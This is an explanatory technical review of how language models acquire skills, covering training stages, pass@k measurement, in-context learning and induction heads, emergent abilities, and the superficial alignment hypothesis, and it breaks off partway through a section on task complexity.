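# How AI systems acquire skills: exposure to data compared with instruction and feedback

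## Training stages and how an acquired skill is measured

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts step by step. For most of the training, the network predicts text that people wrote for other purposes. Developers later train it on a much smaller amount of data, using example answers, written rules, or rewards for successful attempts, chosen to produce a certain behaviour. The resulting model may solve contest mathematics problems, keep to a word limit or play chess legally. For each skill, one can ask which part of the training produced it and whether the model still has it in settings that the training never covered.

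*Exposure* is training by prediction on large bodies of data that nobody wrote to teach the skill in question. *Targeted training* is training that developers chose in order to produce a particular skill, through demonstrations, written rules or feedback. Not every stage of training fits neatly under one of these terms.

### The stages

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Their data, code and intermediate versions are public, so their training is a good example to follow from start to finish. The table gives the amounts for the version with 7 billion weights that writes out its reasoning before it answers. A token is a word or part of one, the unit in which the model reads and writes.

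| Stage | Data | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.9 trillion tokens | the next token of general text |
| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens | the next token of selected text |
| Long-context extension | 50 billion tokens | the next token, with longer documents in the mix |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.27 million responses | the next token of an example response |
| Preference training | 200,000 pairs | which of two responses is better |
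| Reinforcement learning | about 105,000 prompts | a score for each whole attempt |

In pretraining the model spreads probability, at every position in a passage, over all the tokens that might come next. Training then shifts the weights so that the token which in fact came next gets more. For a passage x₁, …, x_T the loss is

L(θ) = −Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where θ stands for the weights. A token to which the model gave probability 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the loss, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds about 4.6, so surprises cost most. Nothing in the formula marks a passage as true or useful; a forum poster's wrong answer is as good a target as a right one. About 76% of the Olmo 3 pretraining tokens came from web pages, 14% from scientific PDFs and 7% from code.

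The product is a *base model*, which continues text. In *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, Lambert (2026) shows a base model completing the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. A model that has gone through the later stages gives Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

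Midtraining uses the same loss as pretraining but different text. Its 100 billion tokens are under 2% of the number used in pretraining, yet they raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average on a set of mathematics benchmarks from 23.5 to 59.8, and its coding average from 19.8 to 31.9. About a fifth of the tokens were synthetic mathematics. Some of these came from new problems modelled on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, with a hundred new problems for each original. The mathematics average includes the test problems of MATH, so part of the rise comes from practice on similar problems, though Ettinger and colleagues removed text that matched test items.

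Further training on any text can change scores, so small trials also compared the synthetic reasoning data with web text alone. One of these trials is better evidence for the data than the headline gain. In it, the synthetic data raised scores from 18.4 to 26.8 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 7.9 to 19.5 on HumanEval, a coding test, but lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by a point and a half.

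Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) opens post-training, the name for everything that shapes how the model responds. Each example pairs a prompt x with a response y*, and the loss is the pretraining loss again, except that only the tokens of the response count:

L_SFT(θ) = −Σₜ log π_θ(y*ₜ | x, y*₁, …, y*ₜ₋₁)

The demonstrations a model learns from are often written by other models. For Olmo 3, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 wrote much of the reasoning that the new model learned to reproduce, and the team discarded responses that failed automatic checks. The amount of demonstration data varies considerably between recipes. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an open recipe from Amazon, used 9.01 million examples with 44.5 billion tokens, of which 27 billion counted toward the loss.

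A demonstration gives the model one response to copy. Preference training gives it two and a verdict. In the older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first fit a reward model r to people's comparisons, so that the preferred response y_w beats the other, y_l, with probability σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)). The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. They then train the language model to score well under r, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it began. The Olmo team took a shorter route, direct preference optimisation, which drops the separate reward model and trains on the pairs themselves:

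L_DPO(θ) = −log σ( β log[π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )

Here π_ref is the model before this stage, and β controls how closely the new model stays to it. The loss falls when the winner's probability rises more, relative to π_ref, than the loser's. In the Olmo 3 pairs, the winner came from a Qwen model with 32 billion weights and the loser from one with 0.6 billion, so nobody had to judge them by hand. Further fine-tuning on the larger Qwen model's reasoning made Olmo 3 worse, but pairing such responses with bad ones made it better, because the useful information was in the difference between them.

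In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards there is no response to copy at all. The model writes several attempts at a prompt, a program scores each one, and training makes the better attempts more likely. For mathematics the program compares the final answer with a reference and returns 1 or 0. For code it runs tests, and for formatting requests it checks every constraint. (Olmo 3 also had chat prompts on which another model gave the score, so "verifiable" is a little generous for the stage as a whole.) Each attempt counts in proportion to its *advantage*, its reward minus the average of its group:

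Aᵢ = rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)

If two of eight attempts are right, the mean reward is 0.25, so each right attempt gets an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. If none are right, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to training. Ettinger and colleagues discard such groups, and Chang and colleagues, in most of their stages, drop prompts that the model never solves. The model has to happen to produce a success before a reward can reinforce it, which has led to a dispute over whether reward training adds ability at all. The reward also provides little information, because each attempt gets only one score, and attempts in the Olmo 3 runs averaged more than 10,000 tokens.

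### Instruction inside the exposure

Pretraining and midtraining use the same loss, and SFT differs only in which tokens count toward it. The loss therefore cannot separate exposure from instruction; only the origin of the text can, and that origin is often unclear. *Position* (2025), a paper on how to evaluate base models, lists textbooks, academic papers and synthetic data alongside web pages among the usual contents of a pretraining corpus. The same text can be close to instruction for one skill and exposure for another. An algebra textbook is written to teach algebra, so it is close to instruction for a model learning algebra from it, but it is only exposure for the skill of holding a conversation.

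Data selection further blurs the line between pretraining and post-training. Ettinger and colleagues kept chat and task data out of pretraining proper, but they ranked their web pages with a classifier whose examples of good text included instruction datasets and chatbot conversations, and they repeated the best-ranked pages up to seven times. The model was therefore trained on ordinary web text chosen partly for its similarity to post-training material. When they later included instruction data and reasoning traces in midtraining, keeping the total number of tokens constant, an intermediate version scored higher on every group of base-model benchmarks, and its mathematics average rose from 43.1 to 48.7.

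Developers can also rewrite the corpus itself. *FineInstructions* (2026) turns pretraining documents into instruction-answer pairs, about three per document, which yields 23 billion tokens from one collection and 300 billion from another. *It's All Training* (2026) trains models in a single stage, with no SFT or reinforcement learning. Its corpus contains almost 80 billion tokens of questions, reasoning and answers, built mainly from some 58,000 Wikipedia articles.

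As a control, the team trained two models of the same design, with 600 million weights, on Wikipedia and on educational PDFs. Neither could produce a valid multiple-choice answer until the team fine-tuned it on about 140,000 examples. After fine-tuning, both still scored 16 to 17 points below the synthetic-data model on multiple choice and 11 to 14 points below it on open-ended tasks. The result is striking but narrow, because the models are small and the two controls still scored at chance on MMLU after fine-tuning. The generators of the synthetic text had also learned from a frontier model's output, so some of that model's training reached the small model through its pretraining data.

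An instruction, such as a limit of fifty words, can be given in three places. A user can state it in the prompt, which changes no weights. Developers can put it in the training text, as a written rule or as thousands of short answers. They can also build it into the reward, with a program that counts words and gives zero reward to answers over fifty. Olmo 3's formatting tasks state the constraint in the prompt and enforce it through the reward. In *The Five Camps of Language Model Development*, Raffel (2025) caricatures specialists in pretraining data and in post-training as each crediting their own stage with the model's abilities, and he doubts that development divides up that way. Judging by these corpora, he is right, and an experiment meant to credit one source has to control what the model was trained on beforehand.

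### Elicitation, acquisition and pass@k

Chang and colleagues call SFT a capability-building stage, contrary to a well-known claim that post-training is superficial, but they also write that it "elicits" capability. These descriptions should be mutually exclusive. *Elicitation* makes a model reliably produce a behaviour it could already produce, whereas *acquisition* gives it a behaviour it could not previously produce within any feasible number of attempts. To tell which has happened, researchers can sample the model from before the training many times on the same problems and check whether the behaviour appears. The president example is elicitation by this test, since the base model could already produce the name and only failed to stop reliably.

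The measured effect of a training stage depends heavily on which earlier model is used for comparison. By the end of midtraining, the Olmo 3 base model had been trained on about 14 billion tokens of instructions and reasoning traces. If reward training then elicits a skill from it, the model may well have acquired that skill through the earlier targeted training.

The standard measure for such comparisons is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled attempts at a problem succeeds. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, applied it to Codex, an early code-writing model, which solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one attempt at each and 70.2% with a hundred. Drawing k attempts once and noting whether any passed gives a noisy figure. They therefore draw a larger number n, count the c that succeed, and compute

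pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

and then average over problems. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, and C(n−c, k) is the number of ways to choose k that all failed. The fraction is thus the chance that a random handful of k contains no success.

Suppose a model makes n = 100 attempts at a problem and c = 2 succeed. The probability that one attempt drawn from the 100 fails is 98/100, so pass@1 is 2%. The probability that 50 attempts drawn without replacement all fail is (50 × 49)/(100 × 99), or about 0.25, so pass@50 is about 75%. Chen and colleagues show that the simpler estimator 1 − (1 − 0.02)⁵⁰, which gives 64%, is biased.

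A model that succeeds in two of every hundred attempts can look nearly incapable or fairly competent, depending on k, the number of attempts allowed per problem. The higher score may not be evidence of a hidden ability, because lucky guesses and faulty solutions can also pass the check. Random guessing on a four-option question succeeds 25% of the time with one attempt, but 99% of the time at k = 16. A mathematics checker that reads only the final answer will accept a faulty derivation that reaches the right number. Correct code is harder to guess, but the Codex problems had fewer than eight tests each on average, so a wrong function can still pass.

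Chen and colleagues point out that pass@k amounts to letting an oracle choose the best of k samples. With a hundred samples per problem, a further-tuned Codex produced at least one program that passed the unit tests for 77.5% of problems. Choosing the sample to which the model assigned the highest average log-probability per token solved only 44.5%. Better elicitation might close this gap.

Failure is no more conclusive than success. One of the example problems in Chen and colleagues' paper has a success probability of 0.005 per attempt, so a hundred attempts would all fail about 61% of the time. After a hundred straight failures, one can say with 95% confidence only that the success rate is below about 3%. Sampling settings also affect the result. For one of the smaller Codex models, the best temperature, a setting that controls randomness, was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred.

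A score of zero can also have a trivial cause. When Ettinger and colleagues tried midtraining data that contained the special markers of a chat format, the GSM8K score fell from 49.43 to 0, mostly because the model had begun to emit the markers and the scoring program could no longer parse its answers. The drop doesn't show that the model had forgotten arithmetic. A claim that a model has acquired a skill therefore depends on the number of attempts allowed, the prompt and the checker. The claim is stronger if the experimenter varies all three and the earlier model still fails.

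### Interaction skills and general capacities

A *general capacity* is an ability that a single self-contained prompt can test, such as knowledge or arithmetic. An *interaction skill*, such as asking for a missing detail or recovering after a command fails, is one that the model uses over several steps with a person or an environment whose replies depend on what the model did. A test can separate the two by giving the model all the relevant information at once, and then making it gather the same information over several turns. General capacity was enough for the task if the score stays about the same, while a drop is due to the interaction.

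A comparison by Chang and colleagues suggests that two models can perform about equally well on exam questions but very differently on an interactive task. Both models were built on GLM-4.5-Air-Base. Chang and colleagues post-trained one, Rufus-Air, and the base model's developers post-trained the other. Rufus-Air and the developers' version scored 86.7 and 86.5 on the 2026 problems of AIME, a school mathematics contest, and 75.6 and 73.9 on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. On Tau2-Telecom, where the model has to deal with a simulated customer and use software tools, Rufus-Air scored 93.0 and the developers' version 32.7.

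That is a large difference between models with the same pretraining and nearly the same scores on self-contained questions, but it shrinks to between four and seven points in the retail and airline versions of the benchmark. The Rufus-Air fine-tuning mix also included a dataset called AReaL-tau2-data, so the telecom test may be close to *held-in*, meaning set in the kind of situation used for training. A *held-out* test, in a setting absent from training, is needed to tell whether the model has become better at dealing with customers or at dealing with this simulator.

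## Learning from examples in the prompt

A language model can learn a new task from its prompt. The prompt below uses invented labels and an invented rule for assigning them.

```
hammer = tesk
apple = morv
chisel = tesk
pear =
```

The right continuation is "morv". To produce it, the model has to treat each line as a word paired with a label, connect the pear with the apple, and copy the apple's label. Its weights encode that apples and pears are both fruit, but the labels can only come from the prompt. *In-context learning* means doing a task from examples or rules in the prompt, with no change to the weights. It is the clearest case of a skill acquired through exposure, because the developers of the first models that had it wrote no data to teach it and used no loss designed for it.

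*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) made learning from examples in the prompt widely known. It introduced GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, and tested it without fine-tuning by giving it a task description and up to a hundred solved examples. Some tasks were invented so that the pretraining text was unlikely to contain them. In one, GPT-3 had to recover a word after a random symbol had been inserted between each letter and the next. With a hundred examples in the prompt, it solved 66.9% of these. It also solved 40.2% of anagrams that kept the first two and last two letters in place, but it could not reverse the letters of a word. With one example its scores fell by half or more, and with only the description it rarely succeeded.

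Examples made much less difference where GPT-3 already had the knowledge. On TriviaQA, a quiz dataset, its score rose only from 64.3% with no examples to 71.2% with many. Brown and colleagues took the scrambled-word results as evidence that the model learned from the prompt, though they could not confirm that such puzzles were absent from the training data. They left open whether the model learns a task from scratch or recognises one from pretraining. The model's failure when given only a description of the task doesn't settle this, since a base model may need a particular kind of prompt before it follows any instruction.

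### Training data that produces the skill

GPT-3's training text is too large and mixed to show which of its features helped the model learn from examples in the prompt. For *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), Chan, Santoro and colleagues therefore built artificial data in which they could change one feature at a time. They suspected that two features of natural text mattered. The first is that words come in bursts, so a surname that is rare overall may occur ten times on one page. The second is that most words in the vocabulary are rare.

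Each training sequence held eight images of handwritten characters, each followed by its label, and then a ninth image whose label the network had to predict. The network was a small transformer, the design that nearly all large language models use. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could memorise the labels in its weights. In a "bursty" sequence, the character in the ninth image had already appeared three times, so the network could also find its label earlier in the sequence. A second character also appeared three times, so guessing the most frequent label would not work.

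Two tests separated these strategies. To test in-context learning, the network was shown four examples each of two characters that were absent from training, one randomly assigned the label 0 and the other 1. It then had to label another example, and guessing would be right 50% of the time. To test memorisation, it had to label a character from training that did not appear earlier in the sequence.

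More bursty sequences and more characters both improved in-context learning and weakened memorisation. Chan and colleagues increased the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, and then to 12,800 by rotating and mirroring the images. In-context learning needed both bursts and many rare characters. It also grew stronger when one character could have several labels, or when different people had drawn the examples of a character. Chan and colleagues had not expected the variation in drawing to help, since it makes the task harder, but it hampered memorising more than it hampered looking back at the examples in the prompt.

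Real language models both know facts and learn from prompts, but these networks mainly did one or the other when every character was equally common. Chan and colleagues then made the frequency of the x-th most common character proportional to 1/x^α. At α = 1, roughly the skew of word frequencies in natural language, one network memorised the ten most common characters and still learned new ones from context. They caution that the best value of α may differ under other training conditions.

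The data alone were not enough, since recurrent networks, an older design that carries a running summary through the sequence, never rose above chance on the in-context test, even with the same data and the same number of weights. The evidence also concerns images and labels, so it applies to language only by analogy. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026), a later theoretical paper, builds the same features, rare tokens and bursts, into its artificial data. It summarizes earlier results as showing that without such features the skill appears much later or never.

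### How an induction head copies a pattern

Transformers move information between positions in a text through *attention heads*. A head computes a query at the current position, compares it with a key at each earlier position, and brings forward information from the positions that match. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studies a pair of heads that together continue a repeated pattern. Suppose a text contains the name "Dursleys", split into the tokens "Durs" and "leys", and the model has just read a second "Durs".

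1. A head in an early layer copies information about each token into the position after it. The position of the first "leys" now carries a mark meaning "preceded by Durs".
2. At the second "Durs", a head in a later layer searches for positions with that mark and finds the first "leys". This second head is the *induction head*.
3. The induction head copies "leys" forward, which raises its probability as the next token.

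The procedure works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training. Researchers can therefore find induction heads by giving a model a random string of tokens twice and calculating a *prefix-matching score*, which measures how strongly each head attends to the token that followed the current one in the first copy. If the search in step 2 also accepts similar tokens, the same procedure solves the prompt with the fruit, because "pear" matches "apple" and the head copies "morv". Olsson and colleagues propose that this looser matching accounts for most in-context learning in large models, although they call their evidence preliminary and indirect.

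Part of that evidence comes from *checkpoints*, copies of a model saved during training. To measure how much additional context helps, Olsson and colleagues ran every checkpoint on the same texts and subtracted the average loss at the 500th token from the average loss at the 50th. The difference was below 0.15 until about 2.5 billion training tokens, rose to about 0.4 by 5 billion, and then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th.

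Induction heads formed in the same window, and the overall loss curve showed a small bump. One-layer models, which cannot chain two heads, developed no induction heads and little in-context learning. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at finishing the repeated "Dursleys" but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed each earlier "Mrs".

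Two changes that happen together may share a cause, so Olsson and colleagues also intervened. They altered the architecture so that every key k could blend in the key of the previous token:

k_j ← σ(a)·k_j + (1 − σ(a))·k_{j−1}

Here σ is the same function as in preference training, and the network learns the number a, which sets the proportions of the blend. The blending performs step 1 without a separate head. With this change, one-layer models acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier. When the team removed induction heads from small models made only of attention layers, almost all in-context learning disappeared. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that removing a head shows only that the finished model depends on it, whereas changing when the heads can form tests whether they produced the ability.

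The evidence is weaker for large models. Olsson and colleagues had no removal experiments for these models and only about 15 checkpoints of each. They also concede that the models may have learned at that moment to combine layers in general, which would enable induction heads and other mechanisms at the same time.

Later results are consistent with induction heads playing a large role, but not the only one. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports strong induction heads in all eight small open models it examined, and removing the strongest one impaired copying from the prompt. In the smallest model, however, removing the ordinary processing block in the same layer did more damage (a loss of 2.16 on the study's copying measure, compared with 1.41 for removing the head). The models with the strongest heads also did not reliably gain the most from context.

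In-context learning in a full-sized model probably has several parts that form at different times. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) tracks the average prefix-matching score of the top 2% of heads, reselected at each checkpoint. Function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task in the prompt, appeared later than induction heads.

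### Sudden rises and the choice of metric

Sharp jumps also occur when researchers compare models of different sizes. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability *emergent* if larger models have it but smaller ones don't, so that extrapolating from the smaller models could not have predicted it. Many of the paper's cases are tasks taught through examples in the prompt. On a set of short arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored near zero until they reached 13 billion weights, then improved sharply. On Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance. Its developers suggested that the architecture or training objective might be the cause, but PaLM, a Google model of the same general kind with 540 billion weights, later beat chance.

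Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that such jumps usually come from how the answers are scored. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵, while the expected number of wrong digits is 5(1 − p).

| Probability per digit | Whole answer right | Expected wrong digits |
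|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.70 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.90 | 59% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 0.05 |

The right-hand column falls steadily as p rises, but the middle column stays low and then rises sharply. A small test set exaggerates the jump, because a model with a 3% success rate may get all of twenty questions wrong.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens in the same outputs, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the strict score but added test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. They also examined the emergent abilities others had identified in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests. More than 92% appeared under one of two metrics: exact match with the reference answer, or credit only when the correct option gets the highest probability.

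Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They found that the loss on six of the emergent tasks improved while the accuracy of small models stayed near chance. They still thought strict scoring didn't fully explain the jumps, because jumps also occur on classification tasks, where there is no long answer to get partly right. Schaeffer and colleagues can answer that multiple-choice scoring also has a threshold, because a model gets no credit until it rates the correct option above the others. On LaMDA, another Google model family, the jumps disappeared when they scored the probability of each option instead.

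This reply is persuasive for the tasks they rescored, but a developer cannot tell from smooth progress in p alone at what size a model will become usable, since a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, concludes that continuous metrics smooth some of the jumps but not all. In some experiments, training runs that differed only in their random starting point split into two groups, one with the ability and one without. Averaging over such runs would give a gradual curve that hides a real jump in each.

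The rise that Olsson and colleagues found is harder to attribute to scoring, because they measured it in loss, which is continuous and reflects partial progress, and saw it within single training runs rather than between models of different sizes. Other internal changes can happen at different times. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) follows three models with about a billion weights each, and compares when induction heads form with when heads come to direct much of their attention to the first token. In the two models trained on the same web corpus, one change came after 10 to 20 times as many training tokens as the other, and one was gradual while the other was sudden.

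### Loss of the skill with further training

In-context learning can also disappear as training continues. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) repeated the handwritten-character experiment but trained for up to 50 million steps, a hundred times as long as the original. In-context learning peaked and then faded, while the network slowly memorised more labels and its training loss kept falling. The network could have solved every training sequence by looking back at the earlier examples, so nothing in the data required it to stop doing so.

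Deeper networks lost the skill at about the same rate. More characters slowed the decline, and a frequency skew of α = 1 postponed it, but at α = 2 the skill never appeared. A penalty on large weights seemed to keep the skill from fading. The skill also faded when the team replaced the images with token representations from LLaMA, a family of language models from Meta.

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) examines what replaces the skill of learning from the prompt in a two-layer network. Suppose character X always had label 24 in training and Y always had 25. A test prompt then shows X with 25 and Y with 24, and asks for X's label. A network that learns from the prompt answers 25, as this one did early in training. By the end of training it answered 24, but only if that label appeared somewhere in the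 prompt, so it was using both memory and context.

To find which layer caused the change, the researchers put the second layer from the end of training into earlier checkpoints. This barely changed the model's behaviour at any checkpoint after that layer had first formed. The switch came from the first layer, whose heads stopped attending to the previous token and attended to their own position instead, which removed step 1 of the induction procedure. The two strategies share the second layer, and its slow development for the mixed strategy also helps in-context learning to appear. In-context learning lasted when the example in the prompt was the same image as the one to be labelled, rather than another drawing of the character.

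These experiments show that a model can lose a skill it learned from exposure to data even as its training loss keeps falling, so developers who train small models for very long have reason to test for the skill at later checkpoints. The experiments do not show that large language models lose in-context learning. The text those models train on has a long tail of rare words, which delayed the skill's disappearance in the experiments.

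### The same material in the prompt and in the weights

What a model can do with facts may depend on whether it learned them from a prompt or through fine-tuning. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compares the two methods using Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model. The researchers either fine-tuned the model on a set of documents or placed the documents in its prompt, then asked questions whose answers followed from the documents but were not stated there in that form. They used invented names and words so that knowledge from pretraining would not help the model.

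One dataset had 3,600 training examples about fictional celebrities. For some celebrities, the name always came before the description, as in "Daphne Barrington" followed by "the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The test gave the description and asked the model to choose among four names. The model was nearly perfect when the dataset was in its prompt. After fine-tuning on the dataset instead, its accuracy was near zero, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because it chose wrong names that it had learned to produce during training.

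A larger dataset described 110 categories of animals and objects in 2,200 short documents, using nonsense words for everything. Putting the documents in the prompt worked better than fine-tuning on them, both for reversed facts and for conclusions that combined two facts, such as inferring from "gruds are abmes" and "abmes are rony" that gruds are rony. The advantage was smaller than with the celebrities. Fine-tuning alone did beat chance on reversals here, perhaps because the model could also work out the answer from related facts in other documents. Both methods did poorly when the only fact the documents gave about a category was its parent category.

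A smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, did worse when learning from the prompt than after fine-tuning on some tests, including the conclusions that combined two facts. Replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense words also considerably lowered performance when learning from the prompt. In a preliminary experiment on an invented procedure for transforming formulas, learning from the prompt worked better when there were few examples, but fine-tuning improved as the number grew.

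The comparison also tests both recall and reasoning, because the fine-tuned model has to recall the facts as well as reason from them, whereas the model with the documents in its prompt can consult them while it answers. The prompted model had already gone through instruction tuning, so its success doesn't measure the effect of exposure alone.

Lampinen and colleagues then used the prompt to improve fine-tuning. They put the documents in a model's prompt, had it write out rephrasings, reversals and other consequences, and added this text to the fine-tuning data. The model fine-tuned on this larger set matched or beat the prompted one on many of the tests. The original documents already implied these conclusions, but the model learned them much better from fine-tuning when they were written out.

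Fine-tuning can work better than learning from the prompt when a model has to learn a pattern rather than facts. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) taught models artificial languages defined by a formal grammar. The direct comparison used at most 32 examples so that they would fit in every model's prompt. Fine-tuning gave better results on new strings from the same language. Different models also performed similarly after fine-tuning, while their ability to learn the language from the prompt varied widely, even within one model family.

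## Following instructions

A base model continues text, so it may follow a request for a tiramisu recipe with a request for a cake recipe, repeat the question, or add background to it. Its pretraining text contains many recipes, though, and it will write one if the preceding words make a recipe the likely continuation. Researchers disagree about how much targeted training such a model needs before it answers requests reliably, and about whether that training adds ability or only changes which abilities the model uses.

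### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining. Alignment, the paper's word for the training that turns a base model into an assistant, only teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". The paper calls this the *superficial alignment hypothesis*. If it is right, a small set of examples should be enough to align a model.

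To test this, the researchers fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 65 billion weights on 1,000 prompts and responses, about 750,000 tokens, and used no preference training or reinforcement learning. Three quarters of the examples came from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, the how-to site wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction. The researchers wrote another 200 and took 50 from an existing collection of tasks. The prompts covered many subjects, but the responses all had the style of a helpful assistant.

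Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other systems on 300 prompts. They rated its response as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and as good as or better than that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65%. LIMA also did better than the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. In experiments with a smaller model, training on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange answers did not improve the quality of its responses, as rated by ChatGPT. Filtering the training answers for quality and style raised the rating by half a point on a six-point scale.

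Although every fine-tuning example had only one turn, LIMA could also hold conversations of several turns, but not reliably. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that an unlucky sample or an adversarial prompt can produce a weak response. The main test also measured which answers people preferred, mostly to requests for advice, explanations or short pieces of writing, so it provides little evidence of how well LIMA handles problems with a single correct answer.

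### Prompts, responses and three rules

Later experiments used even less training. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) gave base models a prompt without changing any weights. The 1,011-token prompt described a helpful assistant and included three example answers. Most of the examples restated the question, gave a numbered list and closed with a short summary. GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored the models' answers from 1 to 5 on six aspects, including helpfulness and safety.

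The 70-billion-weight Llama 2 base model averaged 3.33 with a plain template and 4.74 with the prompt, slightly above the 4.67 of Meta's own post-trained version. The 7-billion-weight model scored 4.33 with the prompt, a little below its post-trained version at 4.47. With examples in an ordinary style and no description of an assistant, it scored only 3.18, so presentation greatly affected the scores. Lin and colleagues found the open models weak at coding and mathematics even with the prompt, and say such tasks may still need fine-tuning.

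Researchers examined where post-training changes a model's output. They had a post-trained Llama 2 model write answers and checked how highly the base model ranked each token, given the text before it. The token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. Post-training most affected words such as "Thank", "However" and "cannot", while facts tended to appear where the two models agreed.

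This comparison makes the base model look better than it would on its own, because it was given the post-trained model's words up to each position. After "Thank you for asking! The", an answer is the natural continuation. A change that affects only a few tokens also isn't necessarily simple. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* that a weak chess engine might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, yet finding the other 5% could still be very hard.

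Hewitt and colleagues therefore tested how simple the change can be. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on only the responses from the LIMA examples, so nothing in the data connected a response with a request. In GPT-based judging, the resulting model still won 43.3% of comparisons with a normally instruction-tuned one, where 50% would mean equal quality. The base model won 2.4% of its comparisons. The result was almost the same, 43.7%, for an early OLMo model, whose developers had not deliberately put instruction data in its pretraining text.

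The explanation seems to be that the base model already connects requests with responses. Hewitt and colleagues checked how often

p(response | instruction) > p(response′ | instruction)

where response′ is a good answer to some other instruction. The inequality held for 80.4% of pairs in the base model and 77.4% in the instruction-tuned one. The base model ranks the right answer above a wrong one, but gives both a lower probability than other ways of continuing the text. Training on responses raises the probability of answers in general, and the existing ranking does the rest.

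Even fine-tuning on a single, narrow kind of response can have this effect. Hewitt and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B only on recipes and asked it how US states got their names. Its answer began with a hyphen, like the ingredient lists in its training data, then listed states and the origins of their names. Models fine-tuned only on poems or on grade-school mathematics also answered unrelated requests, and won about 23% of comparisons with the instruction-tuned model. The exception was a model fine-tuned on chess games, which replied to almost everything with a chess game.

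Finally, instead of training the base model further, they multiplied its probability for each next token by a factor from three handwritten rules. The first rule makes the response more likely to end as it grows longer. The second changes the probabilities of 15 tokens by fixed amounts. For example, it lowers those of "I" and "should", which often began mistaken refusals. The third discourages repetition. With all three rules, the model won 24.4% of comparisons, and removing any one lowered this to between 10% and 16%.

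A model that wins 24% of comparisons still loses about three in four, and Hewitt and colleagues treat any win rate above roughly 10% as a sign of reasonable responses. Their results concern how a model goes from not answering to answering. They are strong evidence that this step draws on knowledge the model already had, since rules this crude could hardly contain the knowledge in the answers.

### Task complexity

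These experiments measure the amount of teaching in different units: examples, prompt tokens and rules. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues convert them all to bits. They define a task T by a distribution of inputs x and a function S that scores an output. The score of a program P is its average over the inputs:

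score(P) = E[ S(x, P(x)) ]

The complexity of the task at a target score δ is the length of the shortest program that reaches it:

C(T_δ) = min { len(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

If the program may also use a model's weights θ, without counting them toward its length, this becomes

C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score(P_θ) ≥ δ }

Suppose the task is to solve 90% of a set of grade-school word problems. A program written from scratch would have to interpret English, plan the steps and do the arithmetic, so it would probably be very long. A program with access to a language model might need only a prompt and a few lines of code. The hypothesis is that, for many useful tasks, C(T_δ) is large and C(T_δ | θ) is small. The difference is the amount of information the model contains about the task.

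Vergara-Browne and colleagues searched for short programs in three ways:

- **Prompts.** The program stores a prompt, with or without worked examples, and puts it before each question.
- **Training data.** The program stores some examples, fine-tunes the model on them and then answers.
- **Adapter weights.** The program stores a small set of extra weights, trained beforehand, and adds them to the model.

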